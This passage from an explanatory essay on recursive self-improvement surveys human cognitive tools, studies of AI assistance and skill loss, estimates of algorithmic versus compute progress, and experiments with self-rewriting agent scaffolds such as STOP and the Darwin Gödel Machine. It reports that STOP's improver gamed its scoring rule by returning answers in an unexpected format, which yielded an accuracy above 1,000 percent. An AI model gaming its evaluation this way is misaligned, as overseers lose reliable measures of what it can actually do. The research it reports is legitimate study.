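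Frank and colleagues then laid out between four and ten spools of thread and asked 14 Pirahã adults to put down the same number of balloons. People did this almost perfectly when they could pair each balloon with a visible spool. They made mistakes when the researchers hid the spools first, or dropped objects one by one into a can. So the participants could tell when two groups matched exactly, but had no reliable way to remember an exact number.

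In 2012 Frank and another group of colleagues gave English speakers similar tasks while keeping them too busy with speech to use number words. The English speakers began to make the same kind of errors as the Pirahã, so a lifetime of counting had evidently not replaced the older way of estimating quantities. Frank and colleagues concluded that number words give people an additional method and leave their underlying sense of number unchanged.

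### The abacus and reading

With enough practice, people can use a physical tool by imagining it. Children who train on an abacus learn to calculate by moving imaginary beads. In 2012, Frank and Barner tested practiced children in India and found that doing a verbal task at the same time hardly disturbed their arithmetic, though it did disturb that of untrained people. The children were apparently calculating with a mental picture of the abacus, whereas other people use number words.

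This could mean the training attracts unusual children, so Barner and colleagues ran a randomized trial, published in 2016. For three years, 204 Indian schoolchildren, aged five to seven at the start, received either abacus lessons or additional standard lessons. By the end, the abacus group was ahead by about 0.6 standard deviations on the researchers' arithmetic test, which puts its average child above roughly 73 percent of the other group. Its lead on two other mathematics tests was only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

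The training did not improve working memory or the other basic abilities the researchers measured. Children who already had good spatial memory gained more from it. Abacus training therefore gave the children a powerful new skill that used capacities they already had.

Learning to read changes the brain in ways that scans can detect. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults from Brazil and Portugal, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults, and 31 had learned as children. In better readers, an area on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere responded more strongly to writing. Their visual areas also responded more strongly to other images, and an area that processes the sounds of speech responded more to spoken sentences. But the area that had come to handle writing responded slightly less to faces.

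Nobody assigned these people to learn to read, and readers and nonreaders usually differ in schooling and income as well. Most of the changes also appeared in the 22 late learners, which makes the result more convincing. Dehaene's results support the point Pearson made in the 2008 debate, that experience reshapes the brain. They don't contradict Yudkowsky's answer that the brain's rules of learning stay the same, because the scans could not show whether those rules had changed.

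### Taking the chatbot away

The abacus and the alphabet give nothing to people who don't practice. A chatbot can do the practice for them.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, some of whom could use GPT-4, a model from 2023, while practicing mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that unrestricted access raised practice scores by 48 percent. On a later exam without AI, the students who had this access scored 17 percent lower than students who had never had access. If the comparison group averaged 50 points out of 100 both times, the AI group would average 74 in practice and about 42 on the exam.

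Bastani and colleagues also tried a version of the chatbot that gave hints, written with teachers, instead of answers. It raised practice scores by 127 percent, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) notes that it largely avoided the harm. But these students did not do measurably better on the exam than those who had practiced alone.

AI assistance can quickly harm people's performance without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through a series of fraction problems, 191 of them with an AI assistant that would give the answer to anyone who typed "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People who had used it solved fewer and gave up more readily. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) puts the loss across all the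 trials, which had 1,222 participants, at about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

Some of this drop may not reflect lost ability. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) points out that people who have just lost a helper may be less motivated or still adjusting. A few minutes with an assistant can hardly erase what an adult knows about fractions, so discouragement probably explains part of the drop. Discouragement explains less in Bastani's experiment, where students sat a separate exam on material they were supposed to have learned.

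Other students have learned more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, with or without a chatbot. Those with access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took without it, and most of the gain was still there a week later. They spent less of their time writing and more reading and looking things up. Students who asked the chatbot to explain things kept their gains, while those who had it write for them did not.

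The students chose how to use AI, so the results don't establish that asking for explanations is the right way to use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* warns that the more motivated students may have chosen explanations and would have learned more anyway. Results also depend on what is tested. The paper describes an experiment with 117 university students in which ChatGPT improved their essays but made no detectable difference to what they knew afterwards.

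Longer studies are less controlled. A working paper on 26,811 Chinese secondary students tracked for 30 months estimates that those who adopted AI scored higher on homework and lower on closed-book exams. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses millions of interactions with a commercial learning platform and finds that after ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on mathematics problems and learned less from them.

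Experienced professionals may lose skill too. After several medical centers introduced AI that helps doctors spot growths during a colonoscopy, doctors working without it found growths in 22.4 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent before. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cautions that other things could have changed over the same period. And the effect can go the other way: customer-support agents who had worked with AI kept part of their improvement when the system went down, according to *When AI performs, what remains?*

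Programmers are the most relevant group for AI research because they write the tools. In an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, programmers with access to AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library than those who worked without AI. If people who build AI learn less from each project because AI did the work, part of their gain in speed is offset by a reduced ability to do the next project without help.

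### What each generation has to learn again

Reading and the mental abacus most clearly change how their users think, but their effects are narrow. Three years of abacus lessons solidly improved arithmetic but not working memory. Numerals help mostly while they are on the page, and number words mostly while people are free to use them. A few sessions with a chatbot can leave someone modestly better or worse off, and so far the losses are at least as well documented as the gains.

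Children don't inherit any of these changes. The children of people who read have to learn to read, and Dehaene's late learners show that a brain can go without the change for decades. Suppose some form of training makes people 20 percent better at inventing. If each generation inherited the gain and added another 20 percent, the tenth would be about six times as good as untrained people. If each generation has to learn it from the beginning, the tenth is 20 percent better than untrained people, the same as the first.

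People do pass on their methods, and methods improve. A child today spends a few years learning a numeral system that took civilizations thousands of years to develop, and never has to struggle with the Greek one. These improvements build on each other, so each generation thinks with better tools than the last, but everyone starts with an untrained brain and has a limited number of years to train it. AI developers don't face this limit in the same form, because they can keep what a model has learned as a starting point.

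The experiments measured arithmetic, memory, exam results and brain responses. They did not test whether people went on to invent better tools after a tool had changed how they thought. Engelbart set up his laboratory to find out, but lost his staff and funding before he had a clear answer.

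## How much AI progress came from compute, data and algorithms

Skeptics can also point to the history of AI. The people who build today's models have the same kind of brain as Lenat had when he built EURISKO, but they have far more computing power, more data and better software. If these larger inputs and better tools explain their progress, then AI has advanced like any other technology, without anyone having to redesign the minds that build it.

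In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a similar conclusion from seventy years of AI research. Researchers kept building their own understanding of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs, and this helped for a while. In each field, they later got much better results from search and learning, which are general methods that can use more computation.

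In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how a language model's loss changes with training compute. Loss is lower the better the model predicts text it hasn't seen. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by about 11 percent, as long as the model and its training data grew too. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that both should instead grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2. Its model Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights as the company's earlier Gopher and almost five times as much training text, and it did better with the same compute.

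So more compute reliably improves models, but a correction that required no extra compute also improved them. To judge the skeptics' argument, we need to know how much each contributed.

### Splitting a gain

Suppose a company trained a model last year with 100 units of compute and trains a better one this year with 200. Its researchers look at how the old method improved with compute and estimate that it would have needed 800 units to match the new model. The advance is worth an eightfold increase in compute, or three doublings. One doubling came from the extra compute, and the other two came from better algorithms. The 800 is an estimate because the researchers didn't train a model with the old method at that scale.

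Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made this kind of calculation for the leading models. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using results from 38 tests, and then used the equation

*C* = *k* · ln(*F*) + *b*

*C* is capability and *F* is training compute. The number *k* sets how much extra compute helps, and *b* stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared smaller and larger models that Meta had trained in the same way, in three generations of its Llama family. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

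*e*^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year in total. On these figures, better algorithms accounted for slightly more than half of the gain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found a similar share, 46 percent, for growth in task length.

But each Llama generation contributed only four models, and the estimates differ widely between generations. Llama 2 alone implies a fourfold fall each year, and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. The full range is 1 to 50. Algorithms could have supplied anywhere from a fifth to nine-tenths of the yearly gain in capability, so both sides can cite estimates that support their view.

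### Why the estimates differ

In the best-known estimate, published in 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly reduction at a factor of 16 to 60.

| Yearly fall in compute | Source | What it measures |
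|---|---|---|
| about 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Compute to reach a given loss in pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| about 6 times (1–50) | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Compute to reach a given capability, using the most capable models |
| about 9 times (3–40) | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The same, using the models with the best algorithms for their time |
| 16–60 times | MIRI | Compute to match a level that an earlier model had reached, 2023–2025 |

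The 2024 study covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. Test scores also rise when developers improve the later stages, so a study based on test scores will usually find faster progress.

MIRI's figure is higher mainly because catching up is easier than leading. A company that wants to match last year's best model knows that it can be done, and can train a small model on answers from a newer, larger one, a method called distillation. Say the original took 1,000 units of compute and the small copy takes 20. That is a fiftyfold fall in compute, but the 20 units don't include the compute used for the larger model that supplied the answers. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason.

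MIRI also has little data. The fitted rate was about twofold a year at one level of capability, based on two models released five weeks apart, and about 30,000-fold a year at another. MIRI forecast a twentyfold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be between twofold and 200-fold.

For recursive self-improvement, the rate of progress at the frontier matters more than the rate at which other models catch up, because an AI that is already the best has no better model to learn from.

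### Old inventions that improved with scale

The example with 100 and 200 units assumes that a better algorithm helps by the same factor at every scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues questioned this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). According to Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), they found that five well-known refinements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 1.5. Another refinement, in which only part of the network processes each piece of text, reduced it by a factor of about two.

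Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the threefold yearly gain to DeepMind's 2022 correction and to the earlier switch to a network design called the Transformer. Until about 2018, most language models read text one piece at a time and carried a running summary forward. The Transformer can relate each piece directly to all the earlier ones. Both changes help more as models get larger.

Suppose the Transformer was 5 times as efficient as the older design at the compute scale of 2018, and 50 times as efficient at that of 2025. The standard method would then show a tenfold gain over those seven years, or 39 percent a year, even if nobody had improved any algorithm in between and the whole gain came from using more compute on the same design.

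This finding partly supports the skeptics, because much of the apparently steady improvement in algorithms depended on bigger computers. But it also means one redesign of the network kept producing gains for years.

Ho has mostly agreed with this criticism of his earlier study. One of Gundlach's coauthors has stressed that their paper only covers the period up to mid-2023, so it leaves out several later advances they consider important, including reinforcement learning. Some readers also thought the experiments were too small to detect improvements that matter only in large models.

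The effect of scale also matters for *r*, the returns to research effort, because compute would stay nearly fixed in an explosion driven by software alone. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 1 unit of compute and, a year later, another with 3 units and new algorithms. The old algorithms would have needed 10 units to match the second model, so the new ones appear 3.3 times as efficient. With only 1 unit, the new algorithms match what the old ones achieve with 2.5 units, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5 times.

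In this example *r* drops by about a quarter, enough to lower an estimate of 1.3 to the threshold of 1. Davidson expects the real error to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months.

### What counts as an algorithm

"Algorithmic progress" usually means the progress left after subtracting the effect of compute, so it covers very different things. Byrnes, who admits to having no experience training language models, sorts them into five kinds. The last column of the table applies each kind to the carpenter.

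| Kind of progress | Example | Size, in Byrnes's judgment | For the carpenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Using only part of the network at a time | Probably less than 10 times since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself | How his brain is built and how it learns |
| Longer context | Methods that let a model take in long documents | Very important, but hard to measure | How much he can keep in view |
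| Optimization | Faster code for a particular chip | Large at first, then limited | The same thoughts at lower cost |
| Data | Better texts, expert answers, distillation | Large for test scores | What he studies and who teaches him |
| Changes in what a model can do | Reinforcement learning, long reasoning, tools | Important, but not a matter of efficiency | How he practices, and what is on his bench |

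Optimization can't continue forever, because a chip can't do useful work more than 100 percent of the time. Much of the effort also only keeps efficiency from falling, because chips spend more time waiting for one another when a company connects more of them. Large training runs achieved 30 percent of their chips' maximum speed in 2019 and around 40 percent in 2024, according to published figures that one of Byrnes's readers collected.

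Byrnes suspects that this leads to double counting. For example, if new chips lower a company's efficiency from 60 to 40 percent and its engineers restore it to 60, someone might record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also count the new chips in full. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. Over seven years that would be a factor of about 16,000, which Byrnes finds hard to believe. Other readers pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, and that progress may have been slower before.

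A cheap copy of an old model shows how the pieces can fit together. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched its results on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimization) × 8 (better data) = 600

Karpathy did not measure these factors but chose them because they seemed plausible and gave the right total. The large factor for data is still reasonable, because OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, while Karpathy used carefully selected educational material.

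Even experts find it hard to separate the effects of better data from those of better algorithms. Gopher, from 2021, reached the same score on a test of everyday reasoning as two models from 2023 with about a tenth of the compute. The reader who collected the figures on chips cited this as evidence of a large algorithmic gain. Byrnes replied that Gopher had about twenty times as much text from books. Nobody outside DeepMind can tell which explanation is right without training the same model on both sets of text.

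### Anthropic's figures

Outsiders have usually had to guess how much compute the leading companies use. In December 2026, Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed some figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years (Kaplan, 2026). Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The largest runs of 2025 had probably already passed that level.

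According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the limit includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic has not simply moved its compute to a later stage of training. The limit covers only "most" Claude models, so the largest may have exceeded it.

Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Anyone who overestimates a model's compute will credit compute with gains that came from algorithms, so some earlier calculations may have underestimated algorithmic progress.

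*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a comparison by Kaplan that shows how much can change after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Better pretraining thus added 10 points to GPT-4o's score, while large-scale reinforcement learning added 22.

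The comparison is rough because Anthropic did not test all the models under the same conditions, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, and o1 and o3 use more when they reason at length before answering, so some of the 22 points came from additional compute as well.

Pretraining has also kept improving. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

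Anthropic may have needed a lot of compute even if its training runs were small. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of a company's compute may go to serving customers, but some goes to the experiments that better software depends on, as Tadepalli points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). Algorithmic progress can therefore account for most AI progress and still depend on a fast-growing supply of chips. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

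### New models, same researchers

Reinforcement learning taught o3 to work through a problem at length and catch its own mistakes. This changed how the model reasons, even though its pretraining was no better than GPT-4o's.

Developers replace their AI models with new ones every few months, so the skeptics are wrong if they mean that nobody has redesigned the mind that does the thinking. Even a larger budget can change that mind, because a company can use the money to train a larger network. That is closer to giving a carpenter a larger brain than to buying him more saws.

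The skeptics are right that people did the redesigning. Researchers invented the Transformer, corrected the scaling recipe and worked out how to reward a model for good reasoning. Their own brains stayed the same throughout, so they were still what Yudkowsky calls a protected level. This history shows that redesigning an AI's mind can bring large gains, but it can't show whether those gains would come faster if the AI did the work.

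It also matters how much the learning process itself has changed. Byrnes's upper limit of a tenfold gain since 2018 comes to roughly 30 percent a year, which is slow compared with the growth in compute. But his figure leaves out reinforcement learning, which another reader credited with making language models capable of advanced mathematics and programming. That objection is reasonable, because a new way to learn from practice changes the learning process at least as much as a more efficient network does.

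People have drawn opposite conclusions from the low figure. One reader of Byrnes's essay took Gundlach's results as a sign that AIs limited to improving software would soon run out of gains and have to wait for more compute. Byrnes thinks they show that researchers quickly get close to the best efficiency a given approach allows. He expects that someone will eventually find a very different approach that needs much less compute and doesn't depend on training data for its abilities. If researchers or AIs then got close to its best efficiency just as quickly, the change would be sudden. Byrnes admits that the history of language models is not strong evidence either way, and his conclusion depends on an approach that nobody has found yet.

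### Soares and Christiano

In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would understand its own design well enough to rewrite it. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced powerful systems without this ability. After AlphaGo Zero, Yudkowsky conceded that he had not expected AI to master Go so quickly, and that events had gone further than even his own position in his debate with Hanson. He took this as support for his position, since abilities had risen rapidly even without self-improvement. But it also means that rapid gains did not require self-improvement, which was his main reason for expecting them.

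In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (2022), Soares and Bensinger defended the old emphasis on self-improvement. Nate Soares of MIRI said it had been a cautious argument, aimed at people who doubted that AI could go far beyond human abilities. He accepted that MIRI had been slow to recognize how far deep learning might go, and he thought people might now stumble into building an extremely powerful AI before it did much to improve itself. One reader objected that MIRI, under its earlier name, had planned to build a self-improving AI, so the idea had been more than a debating point.

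Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback, replied that Soares had missed the main disagreement. He argued that improving AI is one kind of work among many, and that AI will probably surpass people at it around the same time as at other work. He guessed that AI would master between 15 and 60 percent of other tasks first. Machines would take over parts of AI research while people still did the rest, so progress would speed up over years rather than weeks.

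Christiano also doubted that *k* = 1 was an important threshold. He thought *k* would be above 1 well before any dramatic change, while growth was still slow by human standards. People could then forecast the acceleration from the pace of ordinary research. He expected important innovations to reduce the compute needed for an impressive result by a factor of 2 or perhaps 10, not 100. By the time AI doubled the pace of AI research, he expected similar systems to be producing at least hundreds of billions of dollars of value a year in other fields.

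Soares answered that his view didn't depend on self-rewriting. Natural selection had carried human ancestors past some threshold by ordinary means, and their abilities then grew enormously. He thought AI training could do the same. Self-rewriting would be easier for a small, clean program than for a huge network that nobody understands, so it might not matter until late in the process. He suspected that he or Yudkowsky had sometimes confused the threshold for self-improvement with other thresholds, and apologized.

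This leaves them disagreeing mostly about whether progress comes in jumps. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is a useful test, because it was a new idea that brought large gains at nearly constant loss. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. That is a faster rise, not a jump, which fits Christiano's view better. But people still did most of the research behind those first reasoning models, and Soares worried about what would happen once an AI could do science on its own.

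## Experiments with scaffolds and with agents that rewrite themselves

An AI that could do science on its own might try to improve itself, but training a successor takes weeks or months and tens of thousands of chips. A scaffold is much easier to change because it is ordinary software, which today's models write well, and a new version is soon ready to test. Researchers building self-improving agents have therefore mostly worked on the scaffold and left the weights unchanged.

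### What a scaffold adds

On its own, a language model only reads and writes text. With retrieval, the scaffold searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to what the model reads. With tool use, the model writes a request, such as a calculation or a web search, and the scaffold carries it out and returns the result. Memory is a set of notes that the scaffold keeps between sessions, since the model's fixed weights don't record what happened in earlier ones. A control loop determines when to call the model again and what to show it. An agent fixing a bug, for example, might change the code, run the tests, read the errors and try again until the tests pass or its budget runs out.

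*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure the effect of such additions. It estimated how much more training compute a model without them would need to do equally well. One small model that could use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools beat GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools were worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute.

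| Addition | Gain, in training compute | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving similar text | over 43 times on one test, less on others | up to 1.1 times |
| Calculator, search and other tools | over 20 times | unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 times on many tests | 10 times |
| An agent that divides up tasks, keeps notes and learns from mistakes | over 10 times on a programming test | about 80 times |
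| Choosing among 100 answers with a trained checker | over 26 times on a mathematics test | 200 times |

The tools, the retrieval and the checker also took some extra training, at most about 3 percent of the original amount. Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' results and did not have high confidence in any single figure. The gains are also narrower than they look, because a calculator helps with little besides arithmetic, whereas more training helps with almost everything. An agent that costs 80 times as much to run also uses much more computation per answer, so only part of its gain comes from a better design.

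### STOP, a program that improves itself

If a better scaffold helps a model write programs, and a scaffold is a program, the model can use its scaffold to write a better one. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short "improver" that they wrote themselves. It takes a program, asks a language model for better versions, scores them and returns the best. STOP then runs the improver on its own code:

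*I*ₜ₊₁ = *I*ₜ(*I*ₜ; *û*, *L*)

*I*ₜ is the improver after *t* rounds, *L* is the language model, and *û* is the score, the average quality of other programs after the improver has worked on them. This resembles the compiler that compiles itself, except that the new improver can search differently, not just faster.

With GPT-4 as the model, the average score rose over one to three rounds on a puzzle about finding a hidden rule in partly wrong data. An improver from the fourth round also beat the original on five other problems without further changes. It scored 75 percent on one kind of logic puzzle, compared with 21 percent for the original, and 22 percent on a problem about assigning facilities to locations, compared with 21 percent.

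Some of the gain may have come from more searching. The original improver requests suggestions once, while at least one later version keeps requesting them until it stops making progress or uses up its allowance. But GPT-4 also produced better ways to search, such as keeping several promising candidates and developing each one. Researchers published a similar method only after GPT-4's training data ended.

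The same loop lowered the average score when it used two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. GPT-3.5 often produced reasonable ideas but implemented them badly, and only 12 percent of its runs led to an improvement of at least 3 percent. Whether self-improvement worked depended on the model's weights. Zelikman and colleagues say STOP is not full recursive self-improvement because it cannot change those weights.

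STOP also exploited its scoring rule. One version returned its answers in an unexpected format, and the scoring program calculated an accuracy of over 1,000 percent. This exploit resembles the EURISKO heuristic that gained credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical "Gödel machine" that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Nobody can prove in advance that a language model will do better with, say, an extra tool, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

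Their system starts with one programming agent, which has a frozen model and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, usually one that scored well and has few descendants. The agent reviews the records of its test results, receives a proposal for a new feature, and adds that feature to its code. The new agent then takes a programming test. It joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

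On SWE-bench, which consists of problems from real Python software, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 percent. Successive agents learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to make more precise edits, and to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. (Repeated attempts also cost more, so part of the gain may again reflect extra computation.)

To test whether search alone could have found the same features, Zhang and colleagues ran a control in which the original agent wrote every change. This setup could still try many versions, but the agent writing them never got better. Results improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This suggests that better agents wrote better changes, as one would expect, since changing an agent is itself a programming task.

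A second control kept no archive, and each new agent replaced the last. It also did worse, because one bad change held back all the later ones. Two ancestors of the best agent in the full experiment scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only its current best version would have discarded them.

The scaffold also helped models that were not used to develop it. Replacing the original scaffold with the new one raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19 to 59.5 percent and o3-mini's from 23 to 33 percent. The gain was about four times as large for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so improvements to the scaffold don't simply add to improvements in the weights.

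The design assumes that the agents that score best on programming tests are also best at improving agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that drops this assumption and chooses agents by how well their descendants do.

### Editing the part that proposes edits

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that uses test results to decide what to improve next, and no agent could change it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which can rewrite the whole program, including itself.

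On programming tests, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. The more interesting results came from tasks where doing the work well doesn't help an agent rewrite itself. In one, agents predicted whether a conference would accept a research paper. Their typical score on new papers rose from 0 to 71 percent over 100 rounds, but it stayed at 0 when the meta agent was frozen in its original form. In another task, agents wrote the rewards for training a simulated robot. Agents scored 0.372 with an editable meta agent and 0.213 with a frozen one.

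The first result is less dramatic than it looks. The original agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format. Random guessing would get half of them right, so most of the rise to 71 percent came from learning to use that format.

Zhang and colleagues also tested directly whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements. They took hyperagents that had developed on paper-review and robotics tasks, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce a grader for solutions to Mathematical Olympiad problems.

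| What they carried over | Typical score of the best grader after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Task agent only | 10% |
| Meta agent only | 62% |
| Both | 63% |

The task was new to all of them, and each had the same number of rounds. Since the meta agent accounted for almost all of the difference, this is good evidence that the improver had improved. The meta agent had learned to keep a log of how each version did, and notes on why. According to one note, version 66 had accepted 94 percent of the papers and judged only 52 percent correctly, because the previous change had overcorrected. Another note contained a plan to fix this.

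But the advantage mostly disappeared in a longer experiment where the meta agents could keep changing. After 200 rounds, hyperagents that started from scratch reached 61 percent, and those with earlier experience reached 64 percent. With five runs each, this difference could easily be due to chance. Earlier experience gave the hyperagents a head start, but there was little sign that it helped them reach higher scores in the end. When a transferred meta agent started from a good grader designed by people, it raised accuracy on the full test only from 56 to 60 percent.

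### AIDE² and the ignition test

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, kept the budget fixed so that no version could score higher by spending more. Their system, AIDE², built at the company Weco AI, has two agents. The inner agent works on AI research tasks, such as training a model to make better predictions, on a fixed dollar budget per task. The outer agent studies the results and rewrites the inner agent's code. AIDE² accepts the new version only if its solutions do better on data the inner agent never saw.

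In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 versions, and AIDE² accepted seven. The average grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, AIDE² accepted two and four new versions.

The original agent always worked on its best solution so far and reread its entire history at every step. The final version switches between five styles of solution and reads a short summary instead, with a reminder of recent errors if there have been many. On some tests this made its prompts about fifty times shorter, so it could make more attempts for the same money. The changes also helped on tests that weren't used to select them.

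| Test | Original agent | Final agent | Weco's production agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (points) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning contests (percentile) | 67.8 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| Machine-learning research code (improvement) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather forecasting (gain in skill) | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

The weather result comes from a single task with three runs per agent. The programming contests are a stronger test, with ten tasks and ten runs of each. In these contests, the new scaffold could even make up for a weaker model. With a budget of $20 per run, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the final scaffold, while the much more expensive Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original. On the machine-learning contests, however, the new scaffold made no clear difference to Fable 5's results.

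The main run produced a better agent, but it did not test whether that agent was also better at making improvements. Weco's production agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote all 99 proposals and never changed. The production agent was also the product of the two years of engineering, so it would be wrong to say that AIDE² did in eight days what had taken people two years.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call an ignition test. They gave the outer role to version 47, one of the improved agents, and compared it with the production agent that had created it. Each had three runs of 50 proposals, starting from the same inner agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 for version 47 and 0.782 for the production agent. Version 47 reached that level after about 20 proposals instead of 40, but three runs are too few to tell whether this was luck.

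Version 47 may have learned something about improving agents even though it only tied with its creator. The original inner agent might have done much worse in the outer role, but nobody tried it. Both averages were also very close to the main run's 0.778, so the tasks, the budget or the frozen Gemini model may have limited the scores. If so, even a much better improver would have scored little higher.

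### A model that writes its own lessons

Some researchers have let a model change its own weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. A standard training algorithm adjusts the model's weights using these statements. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. SEAL rewards the model for the statements that helped most, which teaches it to write better ones.

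| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage itself | 33.5% |
| The passage and its own notes, before any rewards | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after two rounds of rewards | 47.0% |

The rise from 39.7 to 47.0 percent measures how much better the model became at teaching itself. The gains shrank after two rounds, apparently because the model had settled on a style of short, simple facts.

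In another experiment, Zweiger and colleagues had a smaller model prepare for visual puzzles by choosing how to vary the examples and how long to train on them. They picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and it solved all of them with settings chosen by people. With its own choices, the model succeeded in 8 of 40 attempts before practice with rewards and 29 of 40 after.

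The model's answers about earlier passages also got worse as it learned from new ones. The method is slow because testing a single set of notes means retraining the model and then examining it, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. With 50 passages and five sets of notes for each, one round would take two to three hours if the tests ran one after another.

SEAL changes the model itself rather than the scaffold around it, but only in a few ways. According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a model could in principle change itself with any program it can write. SEAL lets it choose only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then uses to update the model. This is close to Yudkowsky's description of people, whose brains change all the time while the rules by which they learn stay the same.

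### What stayed out of reach

All five systems kept some protected levels, and their gains slowed or had an uncertain future.

| System | What it could change | What stayed fixed | How far the gains went |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | The program that searches for improvements | Model, scoring rule, number of rounds | Rose over one to three rounds with GPT-4, fell with weaker models |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Model, tests, proposal step, choice of parents | 50% on SWE-bench after 80 rounds; unclear whether a longer run would help |
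| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the proposal step | Model, tests, choice of parents | Just over 60% in grading, with or without a head start |
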